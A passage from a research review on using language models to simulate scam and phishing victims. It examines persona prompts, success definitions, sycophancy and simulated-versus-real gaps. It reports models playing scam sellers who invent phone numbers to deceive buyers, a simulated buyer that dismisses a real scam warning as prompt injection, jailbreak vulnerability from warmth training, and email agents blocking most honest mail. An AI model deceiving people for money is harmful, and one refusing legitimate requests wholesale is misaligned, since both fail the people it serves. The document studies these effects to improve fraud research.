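Squire avoided this problem by recording what the seller did. The seller refused or warned the buyer in 196 of 1,200 conversations and stayed in role in the other 1,004. Buyers paid in 61% of all conversations and 73% of those in which the seller stayed in role. xAI's Grok refused every time, so its success rate is 0% by the first measure and undefined by the second. Meta's Muse broke off to warn the buyer in 55 of its 120 conversations. Its success rate is 48% across all its conversations, which ranks eighth of the ten models, and 89% across those in which it stayed in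 role, which ranks second. The 48% describes the risk from Muse as released, and the 89% is closer to the risk if someone removed its tendency to warn buyers.

### Susceptibility written into the prompt

In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, the persona prompt largely determines how easily a victim can be fooled. The most susceptible of their three personas is a 74-year-old woman who left high school early, knows little about online security and shows little scepticism towards people impersonating public institutions. The least susceptible is a 34-year-old graduate who routinely checks callers through official numbers and can end a call promptly when someone asks for a transfer or for secrecy, as a fake prosecutor does.

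Choi and colleagues also simulated two women in their sixties who differed only in neuroticism and conscientiousness. The woman with high neuroticism and low conscientiousness accepted the caller's demands in 91% of her utterances (120 of 132) and never refused. The woman with low neuroticism and high conscientiousness accepted them in 5% (7 of 150) and refused in 61%. Choi and colleagues conclude that such profiles capture signals of susceptibility.

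This result is safer to read as a check that the model follows its prompt. Personality predicts how people respond to phishing to some degree, but a gap between 91% and 5% would be very surprising in a study of real people who differed in two traits. The model seems to have treated a tendency as a rule. If so, the simulation may rank the two women correctly but greatly exaggerate the difference between them.

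An average over such personas depends mostly on how many of each the researcher includes. If a scam works on 90% of vulnerable personas and 5% of wary ones, an equal mix gives a success rate of about 48%. In a population where only one person in ten resembles the vulnerable persona, the rate would be about 14%. The 39% success rate across all rounds of Choi and colleagues' study is an average of this kind, so it can't be applied to the population of South Korea or any other group.

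The personas can also distort comparisons that seem unrelated to them. The attacker in this simulation can search the web for new tactics, and it succeeded in 11% of rounds with web search and 50% without. Choi and colleagues point out that the system turned search on only after two failed attempts in a row, so the attacker mostly used it against victims who were hard to persuade. The lower success rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that searching made the attacker worse.

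They also report that attackers who rushed from one stage of the script to the next succeeded 4.4% of the time, compared with 52.3% for those who covered at least two steps of a stage before moving on. Patience may help, but some of this gap may also come from the personas. Attackers can cover more steps when the victim stays on the line, and the prompt for the wary persona includes an instruction to hang up.

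Squire's buyers show even more clearly how a prompt can decide the outcome. All four personas wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery. Among conversations in which the seller played its part, the credulous buyer paid in 89%, the "progressive" buyer, who wanted a delivery date and stable terms, in 87%, and the cautious buyer in 92%. Caution gave no protection because the cautious buyer's prompt lists several things that would each put the buyer at ease, including paying half now and half on delivery, and the seller is instructed to offer exactly that if the buyer hesitates. A buyer who accepts loses $35 instead of $70 but still counts as a victim.

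The guarded buyer, who paid in only 21% of played conversations, is persuaded by different things. Splitting the payment doesn't help, but a phone number, a full name or a profile with some history would. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, invented a phone number in 16 conversations with this buyer, and DeepSeek did so in eight. The buyer paid every time. A real person this wary might have called the number, or asked why someone would give away a good patio set and refuse cash. The simulated buyer couldn't call because the rules confined both sides to the chat, and its prompt said a phone number was sufficient. The 21% therefore largely measures how often sellers invented an identity.

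Some of the buyers also dismissed explicit scam warnings that would have stopped almost any person. In one conversation, Muse as the seller dropped its role and warned the buyer, also played by Muse, that this was a common scam and that it should not send money. The buyer decided that the warning was a prompt injection, meaning text that someone plants in a model's input to take control of it. It ignored the warning, reasoning that its persona instructions took priority. The seller then went back to its pitch and the buyer paid. Muse buyers reasoned about warnings in this way in 35 conversations and Kimi buyers in five.

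It's also hard to say what a perfectly sensible buyer would do in this simulation, because an honest seller who charges for delivery in advance could send exactly the same messages. In the terms of the previous section, the *d* of the scam is close to zero until the furniture fails to arrive, and the buyer can protect itself only by having a low *k*, which would mean turning down honest sellers too. Squire's study had no honest sellers, so it can't show whether the guarded buyer could tell scams from honest offers or was just suspicious of every seller.

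### When has the attack succeeded?

In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, a case is supposed to end as soon as the scam has clearly worked, for instance when the victim transfers money. But 223 rounds count as successes across only 181 cases, so at least 42 of those successes must have fallen short of the outcome that ends a case. The round-level success rate therefore includes attempts that went well for the caller without the victim losing anything.

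Kumarage and colleagues included such intermediate outcomes in a three-level scale, which two people and a language model, GPT-4o-mini, used to rate each malicious conversation. At the lowest level, the victim resists. At the middle level, the victim gives nothing away but seems to believe the attacker and might be open to a later approach. At the highest level, the victim tends to release sensitive information. The three annotators agreed well (Fleiss' kappa of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). The middle level makes sense for scams that build trust over weeks, but counting it as a success makes the success rate much higher.

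The highest level is also broad, because the guidelines given to GPT-4o-mini allow any information that isn't public to count as sensitive. The attackers posed as recruiters, journalists and funding agencies, and people routinely tell real recruiters things that aren't public, such as their salary expectations. A simulated victim that does the same may be behaving normally.

Kumarage and colleagues also generated 450 benign conversations, in which the recruiter, journalist or funder had no malicious goal. These could have served as controls, but the researchers used them to test software that detects scams. The annotators rated success only in the malicious conversations, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the simulated victims treated honest recruiters any differently from malicious ones.

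One remedy for loose definitions of success is to require the victim to do something. Tewari, Arachchilage and colleagues (2026), in *From Trust to Compromise*, argue that earlier simulators looked only at requests for personal information within the chat. Their simulator, PhishSim, counts a victim as compromised only if it takes a further step outside the chat, such as entering its login details on a malicious site. This is stricter than the rule used by Yuan and colleagues, under which a stated intention to make a deposit could be enough. If 60% of victims said they would log in and 70% of those did, counting stated intentions would give a success rate of 60%, while counting completed logins would give 42%.

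The extra step is still simulated. A person on the way to a fake login page may notice the odd address, get distracted or ask a colleague. A model that has just written "I'll log in now" has nothing else to do next, and logging in has no consequences for it. The extra step lets PhishSim rule out victims who agree and never act, but its victims may still abandon attacks less often than people do.

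At the other extreme, some simulations only ask the victim for an opinion. Sato and colleagues, for example, used click ratings to evolve phishing messages with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm keeps the strategies with the highest ratings, combines and alters them, and has the victim rate the results again. A strategy that raises the model's rating from 7 to 9 survives even if people would be no more likely to click. To find out whether the messages improved, a researcher would have to test the first and last generations on a different kind of target, ideally people.

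### Different attacks on the same recipients

Miao and colleagues kept the recipients fixed and varied the attack. Each simulated Enron employee had a persona and a history of past emails, and continued its normal correspondence during the test. The attackers controlled the accounts of one or more coworkers. Recipients got roughly one phishing email for every 12 legitimate ones, a far more natural mix than the even split used in many experiments. Miao and colleagues also told the recipients to be mindful of phishing, to reproduce the caution of real users.

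When the attacker had no information about earlier emails, recipients missed 21% or 22% of the phishing. The miss rate rose to 49% when the attacker could read past correspondence and wrote to the account's most frequent contact, and to 75% when a second compromised account sent supporting messages. Adding more such accounts didn't raise it further.

The recipients wrongly treated 4.2% of legitimate emails as phishing. With this false alarm rate, one can apply the formulas from the previous section, which few scam simulations allow. The rate corresponds to a threshold *k* of about 1.7. At that threshold, the detectability *d* of the phishing falls from about 2.5 for the attacker without background knowledge to about 1.0 for the pair of accounts. Better-informed attacks were harder to detect, which is at least the direction one would expect with people.

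The value of *k* is less certain because the legitimate emails were everyday office mail, not benign controls matched to the phishing. Matched controls would probably have raised the false alarm rate and lowered *k*. The instruction to watch for phishing also partly sets the threshold, and Miao and colleagues did not calibrate it against the caution of real employees.

Results vary even more by type of phishing. In one setting, the attacker could read past emails and chose its target at random. Recipients caught all of the roughly 20 emails that tried to steal login details but missed all of the dozen or so that tried to gather information for later attacks. These numbers are small, but the pattern was similar in other settings with a single attacker. Recipients never missed an attempt to steal login details, but they missed between 39% and 100% of the attempts to gather information.

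Some of this contrast may be realistic, since sending a colleague a fake login page is more conspicuous than asking about a contract. It may also reflect the model's familiarity with textbook phishing. Either way, an attacker in this setting would have looked far more dangerous if it sent only innocent-sounding questions than if it sent only fake login pages.

Even the recipients' skill at spotting stolen-password schemes depended on the context. They missed between 32% and 59% of these emails when several compromised accounts worked together. A researcher who had tested only single attackers might have concluded that the model was immune to such schemes.

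### Does agreement with personality research validate a simulation?

Kumarage and colleagues had no human victims to compare with their simulated ones, so they used the research literature to check whether the traits that made simulated victims vulnerable also make people vulnerable. They gave each simulated victim a short description of one of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) at a high or low level. Each of the ten resulting personas had 90 malicious conversations.

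Kumarage and colleagues report that highly agreeable victims were consistently associated with the most successful attacks. Highly conscientious victims were too, especially when the attacker posed as a funding agency. Openness and extraversion were associated with moderately successful attacks. Victims low in agreeableness seldom disclosed anything immediately to the supposed funding agency, but the attacker often gained some of their trust. The researchers found support for these patterns in earlier studies and concluded that the simulation captures well-documented weaknesses.

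For agreeableness, the argument is close to circular. The highly agreeable victim is described as "always willing to help others" and often putting other people's needs first. The attacker then asks for help. A model that follows this description will play a vulnerable victim, and would do so even if agreeable people were no easier to deceive. Like the gap between the two women in *VishBox v2*, the result shows that the model can act out a description.

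The persona prompt for conscientiousness describes someone organised and punctual and doesn't mention obeying requests. Even so, the trait is a weak test of the simulation, because published studies support either result. When Kumarage and colleagues introduce the Big Five, they cite studies in which *low* conscientiousness makes people more vulnerable, because careless people are less guarded online. When they discuss their results, they cite other studies in which *high* conscientiousness does, because conscientious people follow rules and instructions. Both could be true of different scams, but the simulation would also have agreed with published research if it had made careless victims the most vulnerable.

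A model may get its idea of a conscientious person from its training text, which very likely includes textbooks and articles about the Big Five, along with many popular stereotypes. It could therefore repeat what psychologists have written about agreeable people without simulating how a person decides whether to trust a stranger. We would see agreement with the literature whether the model was repeating it or simulating the decision.

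The argument would have a further gap even if the traits worked exactly as they do in people. It concerns which victims are more susceptible than others, but an attack success rate depends on how susceptible they are. If scams worked on 10% of disagreeable people and 20% of agreeable ones, a simulation with rates of 60% and 90% would rank the two groups correctly but overstate the danger several times over. Kumarage and colleagues list sycophancy among the limitations of their simulation, and it could raise the rate for every persona.

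Choi and colleagues used human judges instead. Three police officers each rated seven conversations and gave average scores of 4.43 out of 5 for plausibility, 4.11 for realism and 4.16 for diversity, which is useful evidence that the scripts resemble real scams. But one of the two lowest scores, 3.67, was for how well the most susceptible persona's responses covered the range of real victims' behaviour. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to fall into stereotyped patterns. The officers also found the threats milder than in real cases. As with the invented calls to Margaret, we can't tell from believable conversations how often a person would give in.

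A more demanding test of the personality argument would describe an agreeable person only through details unrelated to requests, such as remembering colleagues' birthdays and disliking arguments at dinner, and check whether the simulated victim still becomes easier to deceive. An even better test would use the simulation to predict the size of a difference that researchers have measured in people but not yet published. Without such tests, the match between simulated and human traits is mainly evidence that the persona prompts work.

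### Which way the error runs

These simulations are useful for showing how strongly a result depends on the victim model, the prompt and the scoring, because a researcher can change one of them and run everything again. Squire's 1,200 conversations cost about $18, so expense is a weak excuse for reporting a success rate from a single victim model with a single prompt.

These simulations can't show whether the victims are too trusting or too suspicious. Squire's 61% doesn't establish compliance bias, because a real person who has wanted patio furniture for weeks might well pay $70 to have a free set delivered. The 4% to 5% that Yuan and colleagues report doesn't establish scam hypervigilance either, because a stranger's opening message about an investment may fail with far more than 95% of the people who receive it. Yuan and colleagues say their rates don't estimate how well scams work in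 the real world, and Squire doesn't present hers as comparable to those of real people.

Victim models may not all err in the same direction. In Yuan and colleagues' English-language simulations, scam success rates ranged from 0.8% to 16.5% across eight victim models. If the same scams would work on 5% of people, some of those models were too suspicious and others too trusting, despite sharing an experiment and a prompt. All eight would err in the same direction only if the human rate lay outside that range.

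## Comparisons with real users: why simulated targets comply too readily

In most detailed comparisons from customer service and sales, simulated customers are more cooperative than real ones and slower to lose interest, which suggests that simulated scam victims may also comply too readily. But customers, unlike scam victims, usually have good reason to cooperate, so only some of these findings apply to scams.

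### How a habit of agreeing could reach the victim's role

The usual explanation begins with how developers train chat models. People compare replies to the same message, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they preferred. People often prefer replies that agree with them, so the model learns to agree with users, sometimes even when they are wrong.

In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) tested how easily models abandon a judgement when someone disagrees. Six models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews was genuine or fabricated, and Jittham then told them, without giving a reason, that they were wrong. The models dropped a correct verdict in 13% to 27.5% of trials. Asking only "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers.

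Random wavering is an unlikely explanation. The models were right about 60% of the time at first, so random changes would have made about 1.5 correct verdicts wrong for every wrong one they fixed, but the actual ratio was about three to one. The exact rates may be unreliable, though, because they imply that accuracy fell by about 13 points, while Jittham reports a fall of 6.3. The models are also older than today's best.

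A scammer puts the same pressure on a hesitant target. If Margaret tells Daniel that his call sounds odd, he will insist that he really is from the bank. A model that gives up correct verdicts when contradicted may give up its suspicion too.

This explanation also assumes that a chat model's habit of helping users carries over when it plays a victim. Chat models learn from conversations in which a user writes and an assistant answers. In a simulated scam, the scammer's messages usually appear in the user's position and the victim's replies in the assistant's. Even when the prompt tells the model to play a victim, it may still treat the scammer as someone to help. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) offers some support for the idea that a model can be partly in both roles. It describes a direction in a model's internal activity that separates playing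 a user from playing an assistant, and reports that researchers can shift a simulated user either way along it.

Finally, the model may have been trained on few examples of people losing interest. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, argues that training data contains plenty of helpful conversation but very little curt deflection, stalling or silence. In Chen's account, a model playing a reluctant person then produces the closest pattern in that data, someone who is still thinking it over. This is plausible, but Chen inferred it from how simulated customers behave and did not test it by changing the training.

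### Training a model to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked them questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

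Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, by 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, and by 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. The error rates of these cold models rose by at most 3 points and in some conditions fell by as much as 13, so the warmth, rather than the extra training, probably caused the increase.

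Scammers make false claims, often along with a sad story. A model that hesitates to contradict a sad user may also hesitate, when playing the victim, to contradict a scammer who claims to have a daughter in hospital.

It is less clear whether warmth makes a model more obedient in general. The warm models in this study refused openly harmful requests about as often as the originals. However, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that warmth training makes models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Both results could be right if warmth mainly weakens resistance to disguised requests. A scam is also a disguised request, so the jailbreak result may be more relevant.

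The models trained to be warm were still acting as assistants, and Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish this kind of training from role-play. Their closest test to a persona prompt was to instruct three models to be warm without retraining them. The effect was similar but smaller and less consistent. When users stated wrong beliefs, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in one model and 12 in another. A researcher who describes a victim as "kind and understanding", as the teaching tool in the first section does, may therefore unintentionally make the victim worse at questioning false claims.

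### Agreeable personas

For *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) wrote 275 personas, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, and had 13 fairly small open models role-play each one.

The researchers measured how agreeable each persona was using 40 statements from a standard personality questionnaire, ten each on trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy. The model rated how well each statement described the persona from 1 to 5. To measure sycophancy, the researchers gave the model 4,950 messages in which a user states an opinion and asks for agreement. Software scored each reply as agreement (1), partial agreement (0.5) or disagreement (0).

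In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable personas agreed with the user significantly more often, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. When Shah and colleagues split the personas into a more and a less agreeable half, the halves differed by an average of 0.76 standard deviations in these nine models, and by at most 1.28. (The abstract gives a maximum of 2.33, which doesn't match the paper's table of results.) One of the other four models agreed with everything regardless of persona. The largest, GPT-OSS 20B, showed the opposite pattern, with a correlation of −0.48.

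The study had no human participants, so the correlation doesn't show that the personas differed more than agreeable and disagreeable people do. Agreeing with an opinion about ethics or politics also carries no risk, unlike reading out a security code.

Average sycophancy levels complicate the explanation from training. In the same nine models, playing a persona made the model less sycophantic on average than answering as an ordinary assistant. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the highest correlation, scored 0.36 as an assistant and 0.05 on average across the personas. Almost every persona scored clearly lower than the assistant, including the agreeable ones. The tendency to agree may weaken a good deal when a model plays a detailed character, so a researcher can't estimate a simulated victim's compliance from how the same model behaves as a chatbot.

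### Simulated customers make the agent's job easier

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a standard test in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. The people and the simulators received the same instructions and dealt with the same agent.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose models than with people, which Zhou and colleagues call an "easy mode". It succeeded less often with four models trained specifically to imitate people or users, apparently because those models had trouble following the instructions. More capable models were not reliably more realistic, so there is little reason to expect the problem to disappear as models improve.

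The simulated customers differed from people in ways that help an agent. Only 1% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. Simulated customers also tended to give a full name, email address and order number at once, while a person might say only that they need help with a return. When something went wrong, people complained, while simulators more often tried another approach. *TRACER* (2026) also found too much information and too much cooperation in simulated customer-service dialogues.

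In the shopping tasks described in the second section, Seshadri and colleagues also found that simulated customers were much more polite than people. Simulated customers used words such as "please" and "thank you" in 39.2% of turns, compared with 19.9% for people. They also asked questions in 18.8% of turns, compared with 9.8%.

Yet the agent did worse with these very polite simulated customers than with people on the tasks that were hardest in simulation, which politeness alone wouldn't explain. Across 115 retail tasks, the agent's success rate also ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which of four models played the customer.

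Simulated customers may be easier to serve than real ones in large part because they make fewer mistakes, rather than because they are more compliant. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with human customers and 45 with simulated ones, and judged who had caused each failure. The customer alone was at fault in 62% of the human conversations but only 40% of the simulated ones. People misunderstand instructions, leave out details and do only part of what the task requires. A model that repeats its instructions correctly is easier to serve, but this doesn't make it easier to deceive.

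Newer simulators still differ from people in style. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that a third of human turns only repeated information the person had already given. The newest model it tested came closest to spreading information over a conversation as people do, but it wrote too much.

The people in the τ-bench comparisons were also acting. They were study participants who had received a goal, such as returning an order they had never placed. They could get annoyed with the agent, but they could hardly decide they no longer wanted a refund. If real customers often give up, even these participants may have been too persistent.

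### Simulated customers who keep considering

Chen avoided this problem by studying customers deciding whether to spend their own money. The data are 2,790 text conversations between an AI sales agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service for their adult children. Of these parents, 793 paid.

For a sample of 374 conversations, Chen chose points 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the parent's messages. At each point, a model received the parent's profile and the real conversation so far, and wrote the parent's next message. A language model assigned each real and simulated message to one of five stages, scored from 0 to 4: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering and deciding. The difference between the two scores measures how much keener the simulated parent was than the real one at the same point.

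When Claude played the parents, it overstated the interest of those who later paid by only 0.09 stages, but overstated the interest of those who never paid by 0.40 stages. The difference between the two groups was 0.38 standard deviations, and 0.41 with a DeepSeek simulator. Among parents who never paid, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, while 21.9% of real messages were in the considering stage, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. For instance, where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked "How much?"

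Chen then told the model that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. This removed most of the average error but barely changed the difference between the groups. Non-buyers were now 0.10 stages too keen and buyers 0.19 stages too reluctant. Chen concludes that the model can act uninterested but can't identify which customers should be.

However, some of that difference would appear even with a perfect simulator. A real parent knows things that never come up in the chat, such as whether the family can afford the fee. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, but one is about to pay and the other is about to give up. The simulator has to treat them alike, so it will seem too keen for the parent who gives up and too reluctant for the one who pays. The results with the added instruction look much like this. Their average error is only about 0.02 stages if we weight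 them by the real proportions of buyers and non-buyers.

The results without the instruction are stronger evidence that simulated targets comply too readily. Weighted in the same way, about 22.5% of real messages showed resistance but only 13.5% of simulated ones, and a simulator could match that average without knowing who would buy. Simulated buyers and non-buyers also resisted equally often, while real non-buyers resisted more often than real buyers (25.1% and 16.0%). The simulator seems to have missed any signs in the conversation that a parent was losing interest.

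The close match for buyers is partly misleading, because their share in the considering stage also rose, from 33.7% to 46.6%. The average score stayed nearly the same, so other stages must have become less common, probably including deciding. Simulated parents may therefore be slow both to refuse and to agree.

The study used only moments when the real parent replied, so despite its title, it did not measure walking away itself. The gap could be larger if the data included parents' final silences. A language model assigned the stage labels and no people checked them, although a model from a different company found a similar difference between buyers and non-buyers.

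### What carries over to scams

The findings differ in how much they tell us about scams, because a target can be friendly without giving anything away:

| Finding | Simulated | Real | Bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite turns (Seshadri and colleagues) | 39.2% | 19.9% | Style |
| Short turns, GPT-4o (Zhou and colleagues) | 1% | 29% | Style |
| Tasks the agent completes (Zhou and colleagues) | Up to 77.8% | 63.6% | Ease of serving the customer |
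| Non-buyers' messages showing resistance (Chen) | 13.5% | 25.1% | Yielding: failure to walk away |
| Non-buyers' messages in the deciding stage (Chen) | 4.3% | 4.3% | Yielding: agreement to pay |

In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that helps distinguish politeness from compliance. They call a reply sycophantic only if the user has expressed a belief or preference, the model shifts towards it, and the shift makes the model's reasoning or honesty worse. Politeness and warmth alone don't count. Margaret could tell Daniel, "You've been ever so kind, but I'll ring the number on my card," and the attack would still have failed. If a simulated Margaret says "thank you" twice as often as a real one, the attack success rate rises only if she also hands over the code more often.

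Whether a habit counts as style or yielding also depends on what the attacker wants. Volunteering a name, email address and order number to an honest shop is harmless, but a scammer who is collecting personal details may need nothing more. A simulator that gives its details too readily would therefore make this kind of scam look more effective than it is. However, the customers in τ-bench contacted the shop themselves, and the same models may be more careful with a stranger who contacts them first.

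Chen's study is closer to a scam because the sales agent is trying to get money from someone who may not want to pay. In its most relevant result, simulated non-buyers stayed interested more often than real ones, but were no more likely to be about to pay. This is evidence that simulated targets are too slow to leave, but not that they hand over money too easily.

That comparison may also overstate how unrealistic simulated scam victims are, because the parents knew they were dealing with an AI. People may find it easier to ignore a chatbot than to hang up on someone who sounds like a bank employee. If so, real scam victims would stay in the conversation longer than the parents did.

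Sales pressure seems to affect simulated customers more than real ones, which matters because scams rely on pressure. After the agent made a sales pitch, 75% of simulated replies were in the considering stage, compared with 45% of real ones. After a neutral question, the shares were almost the same. When the agent pushed the customer to close the deal, 10.7% of simulated replies showed resistance, compared with 18.9% of real ones. This difference in resistance is barely statistically significant and is one of a dozen comparisons, so it could be due to chance, but the difference after the sales pitch is much less likely to be.

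The error probably also depends on the kind of persuasion. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found that models and people agree only slightly on which written arguments change someone's mind. The models gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility. If the same holds in scams, a simulated target would be too easily convinced by a scammer who poses as a police officer and gives a badge number, and not easily enough by one who poses as a grandson in tears.

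The same study found that every model resisted persuasion less when it played the person receiving the argument than when it judged the exchange from outside. Asking a model how an ordinary person would react to a scam may therefore give a lower success rate than having it play that person. Either rate could be closer to the human one, depending on the scam.

### Scams that depend on a long conversation

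Simulated targets that are too slow to leave distort estimates most when the scam takes time. Suppose a scammer spends ten turns building trust before asking for money, and at each turn a person has a 10% chance of leaving for reasons other than suspicion, such as boredom or a busy day. About 35% are still there when the request comes. If 30% of those people pay, the scam succeeds with about 10% of everyone the scammer contacts.

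A simulated target that never stops replying always receives the request for payment. If it pays 30% of the time, the simulated success rate is three times too high. The error is much smaller in a short scam. If the request comes after two turns, the success rate is about 24% with people and 30% in the simulation.

The error would probably be less than threefold, because people who leave are likely to be less interested than those who stay. If only 5% of those who left would have paid had they stayed, the simulated rate would be about 14%, compared with 10% for people. Chen's data fit this smaller error better, since the simulated non-buyers kept considering the offer without moving closer to payment. But Chen generated only one message at a time, and a simulated customer who keeps asking about the price for another twenty turns may eventually pay.

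The direction of the error is more certain than its size. People who stop replying never pay, so if simulated targets are otherwise realistic, having them always reply can raise the success rate but not lower it. If the targets are also too suspicious, the overall rate could still be too low.

A limit on the number of turns can hide how readily simulated targets comply. Many of Yuan and colleagues' dialogues were still unresolved at the ten-turn limit. With a limit of a hundred turns, some of those simulated victims might have paid, while many real people would have stopped replying long before. Raising the limit to make a romance scam more realistic could therefore make the measured success rate less accurate, unless the simulated target can also stop replying.

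The studies by Chen, Zhou, Seshadri and their colleagues all looked at customers, so they did not measure whether simulated scam victims comply too readily. Yuan and colleagues' simulated victims were reluctant to end conversations, as expected if they comply too readily, but that study had no human victims for comparison.

*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* describes a test in which a model reads a real dialogue turn by turn and predicts after each reply whether the user will leave or continue. Researchers could adapt this test to real scam conversations, including those in which the target stopped answering, to show whether simulated targets stay too long and by how many turns. They would also need a record of why people left, because a target who stops replying may have got bored or recognised the scam.

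## Security and phishing tests: why simulated targets become too suspicious

In security and privacy tests, simulated people often follow stricter rules than real people do. Plausible explanations are the models' safety training, their familiarity with scams, and their awareness of being tested. The excess caution is better documented than any of these causes.

Each explanation predicts a different error. If safety training is responsible, the target will refuse honest requests as well as fraudulent ones (a low *k*). If familiarity is responsible, the target will be very good at spotting well-known scams (a high *d*) but no better than a person at spotting new ones. If evaluation awareness is responsible, the result will depend on how artificial the test looks.

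### Blanket caution in simulated people

The most direct evidence comes from repeating published human experiments with simulated participants. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, built SP-ABCBench, a set of 30 tests based on 15 human studies. Four tests compare questionnaire answers about attitudes, 15 check relationships such as the correlation between security attitudes and habits, and 11 compare behaviour. The twelve models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100.

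That sounds like half marks, but on the behaviour tests a simulation scores 50 if it shows no effect at all. Each of these tests presents a situation in two versions, such as a sign-up page with and without a link to a privacy policy. The researchers take the version in which people showed the behaviour more often and divide its simulated rate by the rate in the other version. The resulting ratio, r, determines the score:

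score = 50r, if r is 1 or less

score = 50 + 50 × ln(r)/ln(100), if r is between 1 and 100

Ratios above 100 also score 100. Equal rates in the two versions score 50, a doubling scores about 58, and a tenfold difference scores 75. When the personas contained only age, sex, education and income, the median behaviour score was 51.5, which corresponds to a rate only about 15% higher in one version than in the other.

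The formula doesn't include the size of the effect in people, so a simulation that exaggerates the effect scores higher than one that matches it. Some configurations scored above 95, which requires the behaviour to be more than 60 times as common in one version as in the other, a difference that would be extraordinary in a study of people. The behaviour scores are therefore better evidence about whether simulated people respond to a situation than about whether they respond to the right degree.

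In the privacy-policy test, simulated participants saw a sign-up page and chose between giving real information and giving fake or partial information. When the personas described each person's general attitude to security and privacy, 99 or 100 out of 100 gave false information, whether or not the page linked to a privacy policy. Li and colleagues call this a blanket distrust heuristic. A scammer's request for these personas' details would have failed almost every time, but so would an honest request.

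With personas written for the specific situation, all 100 gave false information when there was no link and 21 did so when there was one. Li and colleagues say this closely matches the published effect. The result is still extreme, since adding one link raised the share giving real details from 0% to 79%. The model that wrote these personas was also given the scenario they were for, so it may have written the response into the character, as probably happened with the wary and vulnerable victims in *VishBox v2*.

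Situation-specific personas did badly on another test. People disclose more about themselves on a casual-looking quiz than on a professional survey, but Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed less on the quiz when given these personas. One simulated participant distrusted the quiz because it didn't know who was asking. The model scored 1.05, which means its simulated participants disclosed about a fiftieth as often on the quiz as on the survey. It scored 76 when given only demographic details.

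Excess caution can also make simulated people too similar to each other. One questionnaire asks how often people shred or burn personal documents before throwing them away. With general security personas, 461 of 759 simulated participants gave the highest answer, and 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. With personas written for the questionnaire, 754 gave the highest answer and only one mentioned lacking the equipment. A simulated population like this would contain almost none of the careless people that crude scams mainly work on.

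The 11 behaviour tests cover matters such as paying extra for privacy, admitting to shoplifting and choosing who can see a social media profile, but none involves phishing or any other fraud. People can also give a website a false name for reasons that have little to do with fraud, such as avoiding junk mail. The results show that simulated people can apply blanket rules to requests for information, but we can only infer that they would do the same when a caller asks for a bank code.

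### Is safety training responsible?

Safety training could lower the attack success rate in two ways. The model may stop playing the target, as it did in many of the dialogues that broke off in Yuan and colleagues' study, or it may stay in the role but play almost every target as cautious. The first effect is well supported. Establishing the second would require comparing versions of a model that differ only in their safety training, which Li and colleagues did not do.

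In the study, larger models often simulated people worse than smaller ones from the same family. GPT-4.1 averaged 50.4 across all tests, while the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini averaged 61.0. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 58.5 and its Lite version 63.6. More reasoning didn't help either. GPT-5 scored 60.0 with minimal reasoning and 59.1 with a medium amount. There were exceptions, such as Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of the newer models, which had the highest behaviour score, 67.1.

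Li and colleagues connect this pattern to an older finding called the hyper-accuracy distortion. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) asked simulated participants to estimate obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. With the newest models, most participants gave the exact answer, 660°C, which few real people would know. Earlier models did not seem to do this, so the researchers suggested that alignment training, which makes models more truthful, might be the cause.

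This is the closest evidence to a comparison before and after training, but the newer models may simply have known more. SP-ABCBench offers even weaker evidence of a link to safety training, because the smaller models presumably had safety training too. A larger model might do worse because it knows more about good security practice, applies its rules more consistently, or had safety training, and comparing models by size can't show which explanation is right.

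Email agents, which read a user's messages and act on them, aren't playing victims, but they also have to decide whether to trust a request. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*, Litvak (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 honest ones, and the agent had to follow or block the links in each. Because the test included honest emails, we can estimate *k* and *d*. The table gives averages over six different system prompts, the standing instructions that define an agent's role, so the estimates are rough.

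| Model | Phishing let through | Honest email blocked | *k* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.4% | 81.2% | −0.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.3% | 51.7% | 0.0 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38.5% | 11.1% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.2% | 15.1% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

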